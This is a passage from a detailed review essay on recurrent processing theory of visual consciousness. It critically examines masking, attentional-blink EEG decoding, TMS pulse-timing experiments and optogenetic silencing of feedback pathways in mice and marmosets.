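A mask can remove the figure-ground signal and leave early activity intact even when there is no feedback to interrupt. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* shows this with a computer model in which surround inhibition within a feedforward pathway separates figure from ground. At short delays, a mask cut the second layer's response to the figure from 240 spikes per second to 117, while its response to the background rose to the same level. The first layer's response barely changed.

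Both explanations may be right. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) reports a simulation suggesting that lateral inhibition and interrupted feedback can each contribute to masking. *Beyond core object recognition* treats lateral inhibition, too, as a disruption of recurrent processing. But masking by lateral inhibition would support RPT only if the mask stopped recurrent processing of the target. If lateral connections merely carried the suppression, the viewer might have missed the target because its feedforward signal was too weak.

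Three kinds of recording would help to separate the explanations:

- **The first response at each level.** If the mask weakens the target's first spikes in a higher area, or makes them less selective, a damaged sweep could explain the loss of sight. If they are normal, the mask must act later.
- **Late activity with targets of different durations.** Activity that moves with the target's end is probably an after-discharge. Activity at a fixed delay from its onset fits feedback better, though slow lateral signals could behave in the same way.
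- **The effect of a mask while feedback is off.** If a mask removes the same late signal after an experimenter has silenced the feedback fibres, it cannot be working only by interrupting them.

Researchers making such recordings must also separate the response to the target from the response to the mask. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* reports recordings from inside the human brain. In one electrode array, 99% of the sites responded to the mask alone, compared with 42%, 25% and 5% in three other arrays. If a classifier failed to detect the target in the first array's data, it might be because the response to the mask obscured the response to the target.

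Choosing a later delay does not guarantee that the mask disrupts feedback. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* found that masks impaired symmetry judgements most at the shortest delays tested, although its authors had expected those judgements to rely most on feedback. They suggest that feedback may have begun earlier than expected, or that early feedforward processing was more vulnerable. Overall, the evidence shows that a mask can spare much of the early response, but a loss of visibility does not show which later process the mask disrupted.

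### Masking against the attentional blink

Comparing masking with a failure to see that has a different cause can narrow the possibilities. In the attentional blink, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. They miss it because their attention is still occupied, not because the image is degraded. According to both RPT and global neuronal workspace theory, local recurrence should therefore continue while the wider exchange with frontal and parietal areas fails. A strong mask should disrupt local recurrence as well.

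*Perceptual integration without conscious access* (Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) found this difference using illusory surfaces. EEG classifiers could still detect the surfaces during the attentional blink, but masking impaired both the classifiers and the participants' judgements. However, masking also drove participants' performance almost to chance, while the blink did not, so the weaker brain signal might have reflected a stronger manipulation rather than a different mechanism. A control experiment with a weaker mask found some evidence that local processing survived masking too.

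Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual versus attentional impairments of conscious access*, therefore matched performance between the two conditions. eLife published the final version as *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. Thirty people completed the main experiment. Each target contained three "Pac-Man" shapes, which either faced one another to produce an illusory (Kanizsa) triangle or faced in other directions. Three white circles with short line segments attached could also line up to form an ordinary triangle. Rotating the whole target by 180 degrees changed which parts of the visual field had high contrast. The researchers varied these three features independently.

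A new image appeared every 100 ms. The distractors were red and the two targets were black. The second target lasted 17 ms. In the blink condition, it came 200 or 300 ms after the first, whichever interval produced the larger blink in that participant. In the masking condition, it came 900 ms after the first, when attention should have recovered, and three 17 ms masks immediately followed it. Other trials used both manipulations or neither. Participants then said whether each target had contained the illusory triangle and rated their confidence in their answer about the second.

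To make masking as difficult as the blink, the researchers used a procedure that darkened the masks after correct answers and lightened them after errors, with step sizes based on each person's accuracy during the blink. They could adjust the masks again after every 32 masked trials. Across the group, masking and the blink produced similar detection of the triangle (p = 0.54) and similar metacognitive sensitivity, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors (p = 0.48). A reviewer pointed out that individuals still varied widely, with some at chance and others above 90%, and the authors replied that they had matched difficulty for the group, not for each person.

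### Reading separate features from the EEG

For each feature, the researchers trained a separate classifier, a program that learns to predict from the voltages at 64 electrodes whether the feature is present. In the main analyses, they trained it on responses to the first target and tested it on responses to the second, using the same delay after each target appeared. Separate classifiers matter because a single one trained to distinguish the images could succeed using contrast alone, even if the brain had never joined the parts into a triangle.

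The table compares masking with the blink at matched performance. The effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' difference scores, calculated as the t value divided by the square root of 30. The collinearity row uses a classifier trained on the ordinary triangle in a separate session, then tested on the illusory one.

| Feature | Time after target | Process it is meant to index | Masking compared with the blink | Effect size |
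|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 75–95 ms | Feedforward | No significant difference (t = 1.42, p = 0.17) | 0.26 |
| Collinearity, or edges that line up | 140–190 ms | Lateral | Weaker under masking (t = 2.78, p = 0.009) | 0.51 |
| Illusory triangle | 200–250 ms | Local recurrence, both lateral and feedback | Weaker under masking (t = 4.66, p < 0.0001) | 0.85 |
| Illusory triangle | 375–475 ms | Global recurrence | No significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.84) | 0.04 |

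Masking and the blink both significantly reduced the 200–250 ms signal (F = 162.6 and 78.1, respectively), but masking reduced it more. The signal at 375–475 ms and the participants' performance each fell by a similar amount in both conditions.

Part of the earlier signal seemed to survive the attentional blink better than masking. An illusory triangle contains edges that line up, so a classifier can detect it from collinearity alone. To isolate the signal specific to the illusion, the researchers trained one classifier on ordinary triangles and another on illusory ones, then tested both on illusory triangles in the stream. Any advantage for the second classifier would reflect the illusion. The second classifier had no advantage at 140–190 ms. At 200–250 ms, it had an advantage when participants viewed the target normally (p < 0.001) and during the blink (p = 0.018), but not under masking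 (p = 0.98).

The paper's conclusion that the blink did not affect this illusion-specific signal at all is too strong. The signal did not differ significantly between the blink and normal viewing, but the data were only about 2.3 times as likely if the blink had no effect as if it had one. There is better evidence that masking damaged the signals for collinearity and the illusion more than the blink did.

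### How secure is the link to feedback?

Local contrast is the best candidate for a marker of the feedforward sweep, because the visual system can register it without comparing distant parts of the image and classifiers can detect it early, mainly from electrodes at the back of the head. Masking had a small but significant overall effect on its decoding (p = 0.016), so it did affect the sweep somewhat. The 75–95 ms signal is probably mostly feedforward, although recurrence can begin that early.

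Collinearity is used as an index of lateral processing because many lateral connections in V1 link neurons that prefer similar orientations. These connections could therefore help to join line segments into a contour. But a reviewer of the eLife paper noted that many of the cited studies had examined only lateral connections, while another study had found that feedback and lateral connections interact closely when the brain groups parts of an image. The gaps between the elements were also 2.8 degrees wide, more than the distance at which V1 responds most strongly to collinearity, although some lateral connections reach further.

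The Kanizsa triangle is a somewhat better sign of feedback. Its illusory edges cross parts of the image with no local contrast to drive the neurons, and other studies have linked responses to such edges with both feedback and lateral connections. But the evidence does not identify a single pathway. The reviewer cited one study that found feedback activity in the deep layers of V1 and another that found responses to illusory contours particularly in its superficial layers.

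Subtracting the ordinary triangle does not completely solve the problem, because both figures are triangles and feedback about their common shape could contribute to what the researchers call collinearity. Neurons in higher areas might also combine the separated parts through feedforward connections alone. Noorman and colleagues accept that EEG cannot directly distinguish feedback from lateral processing. Their results are better evidence about whether the brain integrates separate parts than about which connections it uses to do so.

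### Why both sides can claim the result

If we accept the proposed mapping, masking disrupted lateral and local feedback signals more severely than the blink did, even though people performed equally well in both conditions. This supports the idea that people can miss a stimulus in at least two ways. It does not favor either RPT or workspace theory, because both predicted that inattention would spare much of the local processing.

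An advocate of local recurrence can say that people experienced the triangle during the blink but could not hold on to it long enough to report it. *Non-Attended Representations are Perceptual Rather than Unconscious in Nature* (Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues, 2012) offers a related argument from memory. Kanizsa figures improved people's memory, and the benefit was larger in a brief sensory store that precedes attention than in working memory. The paper, which Lamme co-authored, concludes that unattended items have a perceptual character and are probably experienced. An advocate of global broadcast can accept that these items are perceptual but deny that people experience them. On that account, the visual system assembled the triangle, but it remained preconscious.

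The equal confidence scores pose a problem for the local view. If the blink preserved more of the experience than the mask did, the extra experience did not help people detect the triangle or judge their own accuracy. RPT can attribute both abilities to access, which the two conditions impaired equally, but then none of the experiment's behavioural measures could have revealed the difference in experience. One reviewer took the spared signals as evidence of unconscious processing. The authors replied that this depends on whether one defines consciousness by report or by the quality of the percept, and they removed a sentence linking the results to conscious experience.

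The late signal does not settle the dispute in favour of global broadcast either. It overlaps with the P300, a brain response that may reflect reporting or deciding instead of experience, and participants had to report on every trial. When the researchers combined masking with the blink, the late signal fell to chance, but people detected the triangle above chance. Either some access survived without a measurable late signal, or people could answer correctly without conscious access.

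With masking alone, people detected the triangle above chance even though the classifiers found no illusion-specific signal, which raises a similar question about whether feedback is necessary. People may have noticed that the Pac-Man shapes faced one another without seeing an illusory surface, or the EEG may have missed weak feedback. *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* (Banica and Schwarzkopf, 2016) tested the illusion more directly by asking people to judge the orientation of an illusory contour. When masking hid the surrounding shapes from awareness, people did not appear to perceive the contour. This fits RPT, but it would also happen if the masked shapes were too weak to produce the illusion.

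The matched experiment also cannot show what happened on trials when people saw nothing. Noorman and colleagues deliberately kept all the trials, because selecting those that people call unseen can bias the results. The spared signals are therefore averages that may include trials on which people saw the triangle. Matched performance makes this an unlikely explanation for the difference between masking and the blink, but the signals are still not evidence of integration without awareness. Noorman and colleagues propose testing fully unseen stimuli and using the same EEG markers in experiments where people do not have to report what they see.

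## Disrupting visual cortex with magnetic pulses

A visual mask enters through the eye, so it can interfere with the target at any stage from the retina onwards, whereas transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) acts directly on the cortex. A coil held against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, which induces a current in the tissue below and makes neurons there fire. This burst of unrelated activity disrupts whatever the area was doing. Because the experimenter chooses when to give the pulse, TMS could in principle disrupt V1 either during the feedforward sweep or later, when feedback returns.

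### Setting up the experiment

Experimenters first have to find the patch of cortex that represents the place where the target will appear. They search for it using phosphenes, the flashes of light people see when a pulse stimulates their visual cortex. In *Dissociable roles of human frontal eye fields and early visual cortex*, the experimenters gave bursts of seven pulses near the back of the head until the participant reliably saw a phosphene on the side of the visual field opposite the coil. The participant outlined it on the screen with a mouse, and the experimenters later placed their targets at the centre of the outline. A navigation system recorded the coil's position and angle so that they could return it to the same spot.

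Only the participant can see a phosphene, so experimenters also check that the report is genuine. *Graph Analysis of TMS–EEG Connectivity Reveals Hemispheric Differences following Occipital Stimulation* describes one procedure, in which people look at a different point or close their eyes and the experimenters check whether their descriptions still fit. Some people never see phosphenes. Of the 79 volunteers who came to a first session with Allen and colleagues, 13 could not continue because no pulse within the safety limits produced one. Researchers stimulating the motion area V5 look for phosphenes that move, and in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation reveals the content of visual short-term memory* they excluded three volunteers who did not see any.

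Phosphenes show only roughly which visual area a pulse has stimulated. Experimenters often hold the coil at least 2 cm to one side of the midline, but the relevant part of V1 probably lies in a fold on the inner surface of the hemisphere, where the current hardly reaches. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* concludes that such pulses are more likely to stimulate V2 and V3 than V1. Its second argument for this is weaker. After the researchers had deactivated the occipital site, people still saw phosphenes from pulses to the parietal cortex. The paper concludes that the site cannot have been V1, because it assumes that phosphenes require V1. But the same result would follow if parietal phosphenes did not require V1. Many researchers avoid the problem by calling their target "early visual cortex", which covers V1, V2 and V3. A pulse there may disrupt several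 local loops at once.

Experimenters usually set pulse strength relative to each person's phosphene threshold, roughly the weakest pulse that produces a phosphene. Hiding a real image generally takes a stronger pulse than producing a phosphene, according to *Comparing TMS perturbations to occipital and parietal cortices in concurrent TMS-fMRI studies*. The pulse that hides the target may therefore also add a flash, which could mask the target or be mistaken for it. Allen and colleagues stimulated most participants at 120% of threshold. They think phosphenes are unlikely to explain the loss of vision, because the timing of the loss better fits a direct effect of the pulse.

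The pulse reaches the cortex at once, whereas the signal from an image takes about 60 ms. A pulse 100 ms after the image appears therefore arrives about 40 ms after the signal. Pulses disrupt perception of briefly shown groups of three letters most when delivered 70 to 100 ms after the letters appear, according to the consensus paper *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*. The most disruptive delay is about 40 ms shorter for faint grey stimuli than for faint coloured ones, so pulses at the same delay can affect two images at different stages of processing.

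A pulse also clicks and taps the scalp, and it can make people blink. Sham stimulation reproduces some of these effects without stimulating the cortex. For their sham, Allen and colleagues turned the coil on its rim and put a plastic spacer between it and the head. Participants can often tell sham from real stimulation, so comparing real pulses at two different times is a better control, because both feel the same. The researchers also tracked people's eyes and discarded the 205 of 96,000 trials on which a blink coincided with the stimulus.

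The last requirement, as in the ideal test of RPT, is to measure seeing and guessing separately.

### Motion area V5 and its feedback to V1

The experiment that started this line of research used phosphenes instead of images. Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) gave each of a small group of volunteers a pulse over V5 strong enough to produce a moving phosphene. They gave a second pulse over V1, too weak to produce a phosphene alone, and varied the interval between the two. Jacobs and Sack (2012) explain in *Behavior in Oblivion* that the V1 pulse degraded the percept when it came 5 to 45 ms after the V5 pulse. The effect peaked at 25 ms, and at its strongest the sense of motion disappeared.

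The design avoids the main weakness of masking because the activity began in V5, so the second pulse could not have disrupted a feedforward sweep from the eye through V1. If V1 matters only after V5 has become active, the natural explanation is that V5 sends signals back to it.

According to Silvanto and Campana's *Awareness in primary visual cortex*, two follow-ups in 2005 strengthened the case. In the first, whether people perceived the V5 activity depended on the strength of the pulse over V1, not the strength of the pulse over V5. The second used real moving stimuli and stimulated one site at a time. Pulses over V1 impaired motion detection during two periods, one before and one after the period when V5 pulses did. Researchers would expect this order if a signal travelled from V1 to V5 and back.

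These experiments are some of the best human evidence that feedback contributes to awareness, but they support a narrow claim. They concern motion, and Silvanto and Campana note that nobody had yet shown the same for other visual features. The pulses aimed at V1 may have acted on neighbouring areas. The phosphene experiment also relied entirely on people's descriptions of their own phosphenes, and did not separately test what they could discriminate. The timing cannot establish whether the returning signal is a "substrate" of the experience or only a "prerequisite", a distinction de Graaf and Sack (2014) make in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*.

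### Two time windows

Researchers have since looked for the same double dependence with other images. Tapia and Beck report that pulses over early visual cortex most consistently reduce visibility at around 100 ms. Several experiments, including some that asked people to categorise animals or separate a figure from its background, have also found a second effective window at 200 to 280 ms. Stevens (2009) found two windows when people judged the overall direction of a moving display, and pulses between those windows did not impair performance. This gap is evidence against a single long process in visual cortex, which should be vulnerable throughout.

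The case for feedback is less clear when no gap separates the early and late effects. In one experiment that Tapia and Beck describe, people judged whether a briefly flashed picture contained an animal. Pulses over early visual cortex slowed their judgements and lowered their visibility ratings at delays from 90 to 210 ms. Pulses over the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects, did so only at 150 ms. Tapia and Beck take the earlier effects to reflect the feedforward sweep through the two areas and the effect at 210 ms to reflect feedback from the higher area. The order of the effects makes this interpretation reasonable, but early visual cortex was vulnerable both before and after the higher area, and it might simply have been supplying visual detail the whole time.

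A pulse about 100 ms after the mask can also make people see the mask less well and the hidden target much better. Tapia and Beck report that researchers have taken this as evidence of recurrent processing. On that account, the pulse interrupts later processing of the mask that would otherwise have displaced the target. The target's signal must have survived until then. But the pulse might also have weakened the mask's forward signal, which would have made the target easier to see too.

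### Does a pulse at 100 ms disrupt feedback?

Jacobs and Sack put the most reliable window at about 90 ms and describe a disagreement about what pulses disrupt at that time. Researchers who also find an earlier window assume that pulses at 90 ms disrupt feedback, while those who also find a later window assume that they disrupt the feedforward sweep. The effect at 90 ms may be the same in both cases, differing only in whether it is the first or second effect found.

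Timing alone is unlikely to show whether a pulse disrupted feedforward or recurrent activity. Tapia and Beck note that the effective delays range from 60 to 140 ms across experiments, so some pulses probably struck while the feedforward signal was still arriving. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* tested whether fast motion reaches V5 by a direct route that bypasses V1. Pulses over V5 impaired people's forced choices about fast motion at 53 ms, and about slow motion at a later delay. If fast and slow motion do take different routes, no single cutoff time separates feedforward from recurrent activity in V5.

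Priming offers a more direct test. A stimulus that people do not see can still speed up or slow down their response to the next one, and RPT attributes this to the feedforward sweep. A pulse that stops only feedback should therefore remove awareness of the first stimulus but leave its priming effect. Jacobs and Sack tested this by replacing the usual visual mask with a pulse. At 80 and 100 ms, the pulse impaired recognition of the first stimulus and also reduced priming. Tapia and Beck found only a handful of such experiments, with differing methods, but in all of them pulses between 60 and 100 ms reduced or abolished priming.

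Jacobs and Sack then tested a wider range of times, giving pulses from 80 ms before the first stimulus to 300 ms after it, in steps of 20 ms. They also asked people whether they had been aware of that stimulus. The pulses impaired recognition, reported awareness and priming at about the same times. They found no later window in which pulses impaired awareness alone, although recurrent processing theories predict one.

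Defenders of local recurrence could reply, as Jacobs and Sack suggest, that the selective window might have fallen between two of the tested times, because feedback between neighbouring visual areas begins only milliseconds after the sweep. This is plausible, but it also weakens the older evidence for the theory. If 20 ms steps are too coarse to separate the sweep from local feedback, we cannot conclude from a loss of awareness at 100 ms that the pulse disrupted feedback rather than the sweep.

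Some findings do suggest that the window contains both kinds of activity. Jacobs and Sack report an experiment by de Graaf and colleagues in which pulses began to impair the perception of faces and of striped gratings at the same delay, but stopped impairing gratings sooner. Perceiving faces may need a longer exchange with distant areas, although it might also need V1's forward output for longer. Hurme, Koivisto and colleagues (2017), cited by Allen and colleagues, concluded that early processing in V1 is necessary for both conscious and unconscious vision and late processing only for conscious vision, as RPT predicts. The same group's later work on motion was less favourable to RPT, because they found that unconscious perception also needed V1 during the early feedback period.

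### Blindsight by magnetic pulse

Researchers call it TMS-induced blindsight when a pulse makes people deny seeing a target that they can still identify above chance. Unlike blindsight in patients, it is momentary and occurs in healthy people. A clear case would provide the dissociation that RPT requires, provided the pulse disrupted feedback and not the feedforward sweep.

One experiment, described by Tapia and Beck, seems to come close. It compared masks and pulses in the same people with the same targets. Both lowered visibility ratings, but neither stopped people from choosing correctly where the target had been. However, the pulse worked best at 75 ms, only about 15 ms after the signal would have reached the cortex, so it may have weakened the feedforward sweep and still left enough information for an easy choice about location.

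A "no" answer also doesn't prove that a person saw nothing. A cautious person with a faint impression of an arrow pointing left may say they didn't see it because they are not sure, then use that impression to guess its direction correctly. Their answers look like blindsight, but they had some experience of the arrow. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, examined whether this response bias could explain the effect. Allen and colleagues list that study among several that failed to separate conscious and unconscious perception completely.

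### The experiment by Allen and colleagues

Earlier experiments had shown that a single pulse often reduces awareness but rarely changes how well people can guess about targets they say they did not see. If unconscious perception depends on the sweep, a well-timed pulse should impair that perception. Allen and colleagues therefore gave pulses in pairs. One pulse, 110 ms after the target appeared, was meant to suppress awareness. The other came at 30 or 70 ms, to disrupt the sweep, or at 150 or 190 ms, to disrupt later processing. On a fifth of the trials, they gave only the 110 ms pulse.

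Fifty people completed the experiment, which took each person 8 to 12 hours over several days. Each did 1,920 trials, half with real pulses and half with sham. The target was an arrow that appeared for 20 ms within a patch of flickering noise. Half the trials contained the arrow, a quarter contained a different shape, and the rest contained only noise. Before the main sessions, the researchers adjusted the arrow's brightness until each person detected it at an intermediate level.

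After every trial, participants answered three questions, in an order that varied between blocks. Did you consciously see the arrow? Did you see something? Was it pointing left or right? The researchers used the answers to calculate several scores:

- **Conscious detection** is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. If someone reports the arrow on 60% of the arrow trials that count and gives false alarms on 10% of the others, the score is 0.5.
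- **Unseen discrimination** is the proportion of correct left or right answers on arrow trials where the person said no to both of the other questions. Chance is 0.5.
- **Response criterion** is the willingness to report awareness whatever is on the screen. The researchers calculated it by dividing the false alarm rate by one minus the detection score, which gives 0.2 in the example above.

They also tried to measure phenomenal consciousness without access by counting the arrow trials on which a person claimed to have seen the arrow but gave the wrong direction. The idea came from memory experiments like those Lamme relies on, in which people say they saw a whole array but can report only part of it.

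Allen and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses. First, the 110 ms pulse should reduce conscious detection while leaving unseen discrimination above chance. Second, adding an early pulse should impair unseen discrimination more than adding a late one. Third, adding a late pulse should reduce the phenomenal measure more than adding an early one.

### What the pulses changed

The table gives the main results. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, so values near 1 are uninformative and values well below 1 favour no effect. The Bayes factors here use a default assumption about the likely size of an effect. Differences between early and late pulses are relative to sham pulses at the same times.

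| Comparison | Measure | Difference | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ms pulse alone against sham | Conscious detection | 0.08 lower | 8.4 |
| 110 ms pulse alone against sham | Unseen discrimination | 0.09 lower | 4.0 |
| Early against late pulses | Unseen discrimination | 0.03 lower with early pulses | 0.9 |
| 30 ms against 190 ms | Unseen discrimination | 0.08 lower at 30 ms | 32 |
| Early against late pulses | Conscious detection | 0.06 lower with early pulses | 188 |
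| Early against late pulses | Phenomenal measure | No clear difference | 0.17 |
| Early against late pulses | Response criterion (exploratory) | 0.03 higher with late pulses | 1.3 |

The 110 ms pulse reduced both detection and the accuracy of people's guesses, so it did not produce clean blindsight. People still guessed the direction of unseen arrows correctly 65% of the time, well above chance. The pulse had lowered this accuracy by 9 percentage points, which implies roughly 74% under sham. That is high for arrows people had twice denied seeing, so they may have answered "no" to some of them out of caution.

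The evidence that early pulses impaired unseen discrimination is uneven. The researchers had planned to collect data until their main Bayes factor for this comparison reached 3 or fell to a third. It finished at 3.8 under the planned prior, which was chosen to suit small effects, but is 0.9 under the default prior. The evidence for a difference between the earliest and latest pulses is much stronger, with a Bayes factor of about 89 under the planned prior and 32 under the default, so this part of the prediction looks sound. These analyses excluded eight people who could not guess unseen arrows above chance even under sham.

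Early pulses also reduced conscious detection more than late ones did, by 0.06 on the detection score (d = 0.60). This was the clearest result, and Allen and colleagues had not expected it. If the sweep supported only unconscious perception and later activity supported conscious perception, late pulses should have reduced detection more.

The phenomenal measure does not support RPT, but it may not measure phenomenal experience. Real pulses raised it by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with sham, and the timing of the added pulse, early or late, made no clear difference. Someone who says yes too readily and then guesses the direction will also produce "seen but wrong" answers. Allen and colleagues accept that the pulses may have disturbed people's decisions and reports without giving them experiences they could not access.

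### The sequencing problem

An early pulse that degrades the feedforward sweep also degrades the feedback that follows, and it may leave the cortex in an altered state for some time. A late pulse cannot affect a sweep that has already finished. Early pulses could therefore impair awareness more than late ones even if awareness consisted entirely in recurrent processing.

The shared pulse also makes the comparison harder. If the signal reached V1 at 60 ms, the 110 ms pulse struck 50 ms later, when local recurrence was probably under way. Every real-pulse trial included this pulse, so recurrent processing was disturbed before a late pulse arrived. The late pulses struck 90 and 130 ms after the signal arrived and could disrupt only what was left. If local recurrence had finished by then, they came too late to test it. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is therefore relative.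 They needed the shared pulse because single pulses had barely affected unseen discrimination in earlier experiments and in their own pilot work.

The strongest evidence about unseen discrimination comes from the 30 ms pulse, which struck about 30 ms before the arrow's signal would have reached V1. The pulse must therefore have affected the sweep indirectly, by leaving the cortex less able to process the signal when it arrived. Tapia and Beck suggest that pulses this early work by changing the state of the brain, and they note that researchers have had trouble replicating effects at delays of up to 60 ms.

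### Perception and report

Allen and colleagues propose that early visual processing is broadly perceptual, whether or not people report seeing the stimulus, and that later recurrent processing has more to do with the decision to report it. They base the second claim on the response criterion, since late pulses made people more willing to claim awareness than early pulses did, regardless of what had appeared.

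This half of the proposal has weak support. The analysis was exploratory, and its default Bayes factor of 1.3 is close to no evidence. When the researchers analysed the "arrow" and "something" questions separately, neither showed a significant difference in criterion between early and late pulses. False alarms were also rare, so a few answers could shift the score. In 111 of the 500 combinations of participant, pulse timing and real or sham stimulation, people made five or fewer false alarms in 96 opportunities. People may also have mistaken some phosphenes for a stimulus.

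Lamme, who lets neural evidence overrule behaviour, could argue that the criterion shift supports RPT because a measure that depends on late activity is for that reason the better measure of consciousness. Allen and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that critics could call it circular. The reply would also have to explain why late pulses made people more willing to report awareness, since disrupting the process that produces awareness should presumably leave them with less to report.

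A better defence is that the sweep only enables conscious perception by giving recurrent processing its input. Allen and colleagues reply that the distinction between enabling and constituting is hard to maintain, and that if detection depends more on early activity, it is hard to see why early activity should be less closely tied to consciousness. But the size of a causal effect does not show what an experience consists in, and RPT already predicts that losing the sweep impairs both kinds of perception.

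Even with this defence, the experiment does not support the theory. Support would have required late pulses to reduce detection while sparing discrimination, and Allen and colleagues did not find that pattern. Their result counts against a simple division in which early activity is unconscious, late activity is conscious and each can be disrupted on its own. It leaves open whether local recurrence in the first 50 ms or so after the signal arrives is necessary for seeing, because no pulse isolated that period.

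A more decisive TMS experiment would give single pulses in much finer steps across that period and measure awareness, forced choice and priming on the same trials. EEG could help check whether the first response in higher visual areas still occurred, and researchers already combine it with TMS to measure the complexity of the brain's response to a pulse. If pulses at some delay reduced awareness but left forced-choice performance, priming and that first response intact, this would support RPT by showing the selective effect that Jacobs and Sack looked for in 20 ms steps and did not find.

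## Silencing feedback in animals

A magnetic pulse disturbs all the fibres in a patch of cortex, whichever way their signals travel. In animals, researchers can target chosen neurons with optogenetics. They give those neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein called an opsin, then control the neurons by shining light on the brain.

Light can silence neurons in two ways. Some opsins suppress the cell that carries them. *Light Up the Brain* (Lee, Lavoie and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these that respond to yellow light. Researchers can also put an excitatory opsin into the cortex's inhibitory neurons, so that light makes those neurons fire and suppress their neighbours. This can shut down a whole patch of cortex, but it cannot single out the neurons that send feedback.

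To silence one feedback pathway, researchers inject a virus carrying the gene for a suppressive opsin into the higher area. The infected neurons make the opsin, which spreads along their whole length, including the axon terminals in the lower area. The researchers then shine light only on the lower area, so that the terminals stop passing on signals while the cell bodies keep working.

### Three places to shine the light

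Experimenters have used these methods in three main ways to test the late activity on which RPT depends.

| Intervention | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing V1 after a delay | All later V1 activity, whether it comes from feedback, lateral connections or the eye | V1's first response and the signal it has already sent forward |
| Silencing a higher area | The area's own processing, its feedback to V1 and its output to other areas | V1's input from the eye and its feedback from other areas |
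| Silencing feedback terminals in V1 | One area's signals to V1 | The cell bodies in the higher area and V1's other inputs |

Delayed silencing of V1 does what a late magnetic pulse is supposed to do, but for longer and more completely. However, the picture usually stays on the screen after the silencing light comes on, so the light blocks V1's response to continuing input from the eye as well as its response to feedback. Silencing the feedback terminals comes closest to the ideal test of RPT, although it affects feedback from only one of the many areas that send it to V1.

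### Late V1 activity and texture figures

The mouse experiment most relevant to RPT used figures like those Lamme had shown to monkeys. In preparatory work by Schnabel and colleagues, mice could detect such figures even when their size, position or phase changed. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) then tested whether the animals need the late part of the V1 response. They silenced V1 after the first response had passed.

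The mice had to detect figures that differed in contrast from a plain background and figures that differed only in orientation from a textured background. According to the summary in *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*, mice could still detect the contrast figures while V1 was briefly silenced, but not the texture figures. Kirchberger and colleagues concluded that separating a figure from its background requires the delayed phase of V1 activity.

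The contrast figures served as a control. The mice could still detect them, so the light had not simply blinded the animals, distracted them or stopped them from responding. The control would be stronger if the two tasks were equally difficult, since almost any disturbance impairs performance more on a harder task. The mice may also have detected the contrast figures through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eye and contributes even to the detection of more complex figures.

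The successful task matters as much to RPT as the failed one, because the theory implies that a mouse without the necessary recurrent processing has no visual experience of the contrast figure, however well it detects it. Its success would be a form of blindsight. But the mouse might have seen the figure, in which case late V1 activity is necessary for a particular visual computation but not for seeing in general. The experiment included no measure that could distinguish these possibilities.

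The failures are ambiguous too. A mouse that fails to find a texture figure may still have seen the whole display as a field of line segments, but failed to pick out the region where they were tilted differently. The phrase "render objects invisible", used in the institute's press text published by Medical Xpress, is therefore stronger than these failures justify.

### Where the figure signal comes from

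Kirchberger and colleagues also looked for the source of the late activity. Neurons in higher visual areas, like those in V1, responded more strongly to figures than to backgrounds. When the researchers silenced these higher areas, the difference between V1's responses to figures and backgrounds shrank. This is more direct evidence of feedback than the timing of a signal.

Some of the difference remained, though, and might have come from lateral connections within V1, from higher areas that the light did not reach, or from neurons that the light reached but did not fully silence. Mouse V1 connects with at least nine higher visual areas, so silencing a few of them may leave a good deal of feedback in place.

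The two main findings also leave open whether mice need feedback to detect texture figures. Mice need late V1 activity for this task, and feedback contributes to that activity, but late V1 activity has other components that the mice might have depended on instead. To test whether they need the feedback, an experimenter would have to remove only the feedback while the mouse performed the task.

The study also examined the local circuit that feedback acts on. VIP and somatostatin neurons are two of the three major kinds of inhibitory neuron that Lee and colleagues describe in the cortex, each named after a molecule it produces. Somatostatin neurons inhibit pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons. VIP neurons mainly inhibit somatostatin neurons, so when they fire, they release the pyramidal cells from inhibition. Kirchberger and colleagues found that figures increased VIP activity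 and suppressed somatostatin neurons. When they silenced the VIP neurons, the figure signal in V1 shrank.

The VIP result makes it harder to decide what counts as feedback. Silencing VIP neurons leaves the feedback fibres intact but removes part of their effect. An experimenter who checked only that signals were still arriving from higher areas would wrongly conclude that recurrent processing was normal. RPT does not specify whether the recurrence that matters is the arrival of the signal or the change it produces in V1.

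Two related experiments used stimuli that gave the studied V1 neurons little or nothing to respond to directly. *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1 in the absence of feedforward input* (2023) reports that responses to a grey disk covering the neurons' receptive fields began late, were strongest in the layers that receive feedback, and were larger when the disk looked like an object in front of the background than when it looked like a hole. In the other experiment, mice saw moving stripes that were partly illusory. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Neuroscience News, V1 responded later to illusory stripes than to real ones, and silencing higher areas weakened only the response to the illusion.

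The illusion result is close to what a test of RPT requires, because the manipulation reduced V1's response to an inferred stimulus but spared its response to a real one. The next experiment showed that researchers cannot rely on such a clean separation.

### Silencing only the terminals

The experiment by Nurminen and colleagues is the model for silencing a single feedback pathway, in this case from V2 to V1. They injected a virus into V2 of marmosets, small monkeys whose visual cortex is organised much like that of other primates. The virus carried the gene for ArchT, an opsin that suppresses neurons in response to light. A few months later, they shone a laser on V1 while shielding V2, and recorded from V1 with a row of 24 electrode contacts. They chose a combination of viruses that infected V2 neurons but almost no V1 neurons, because the laser would have directly silenced any V1 neurons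 that contained the opsin.

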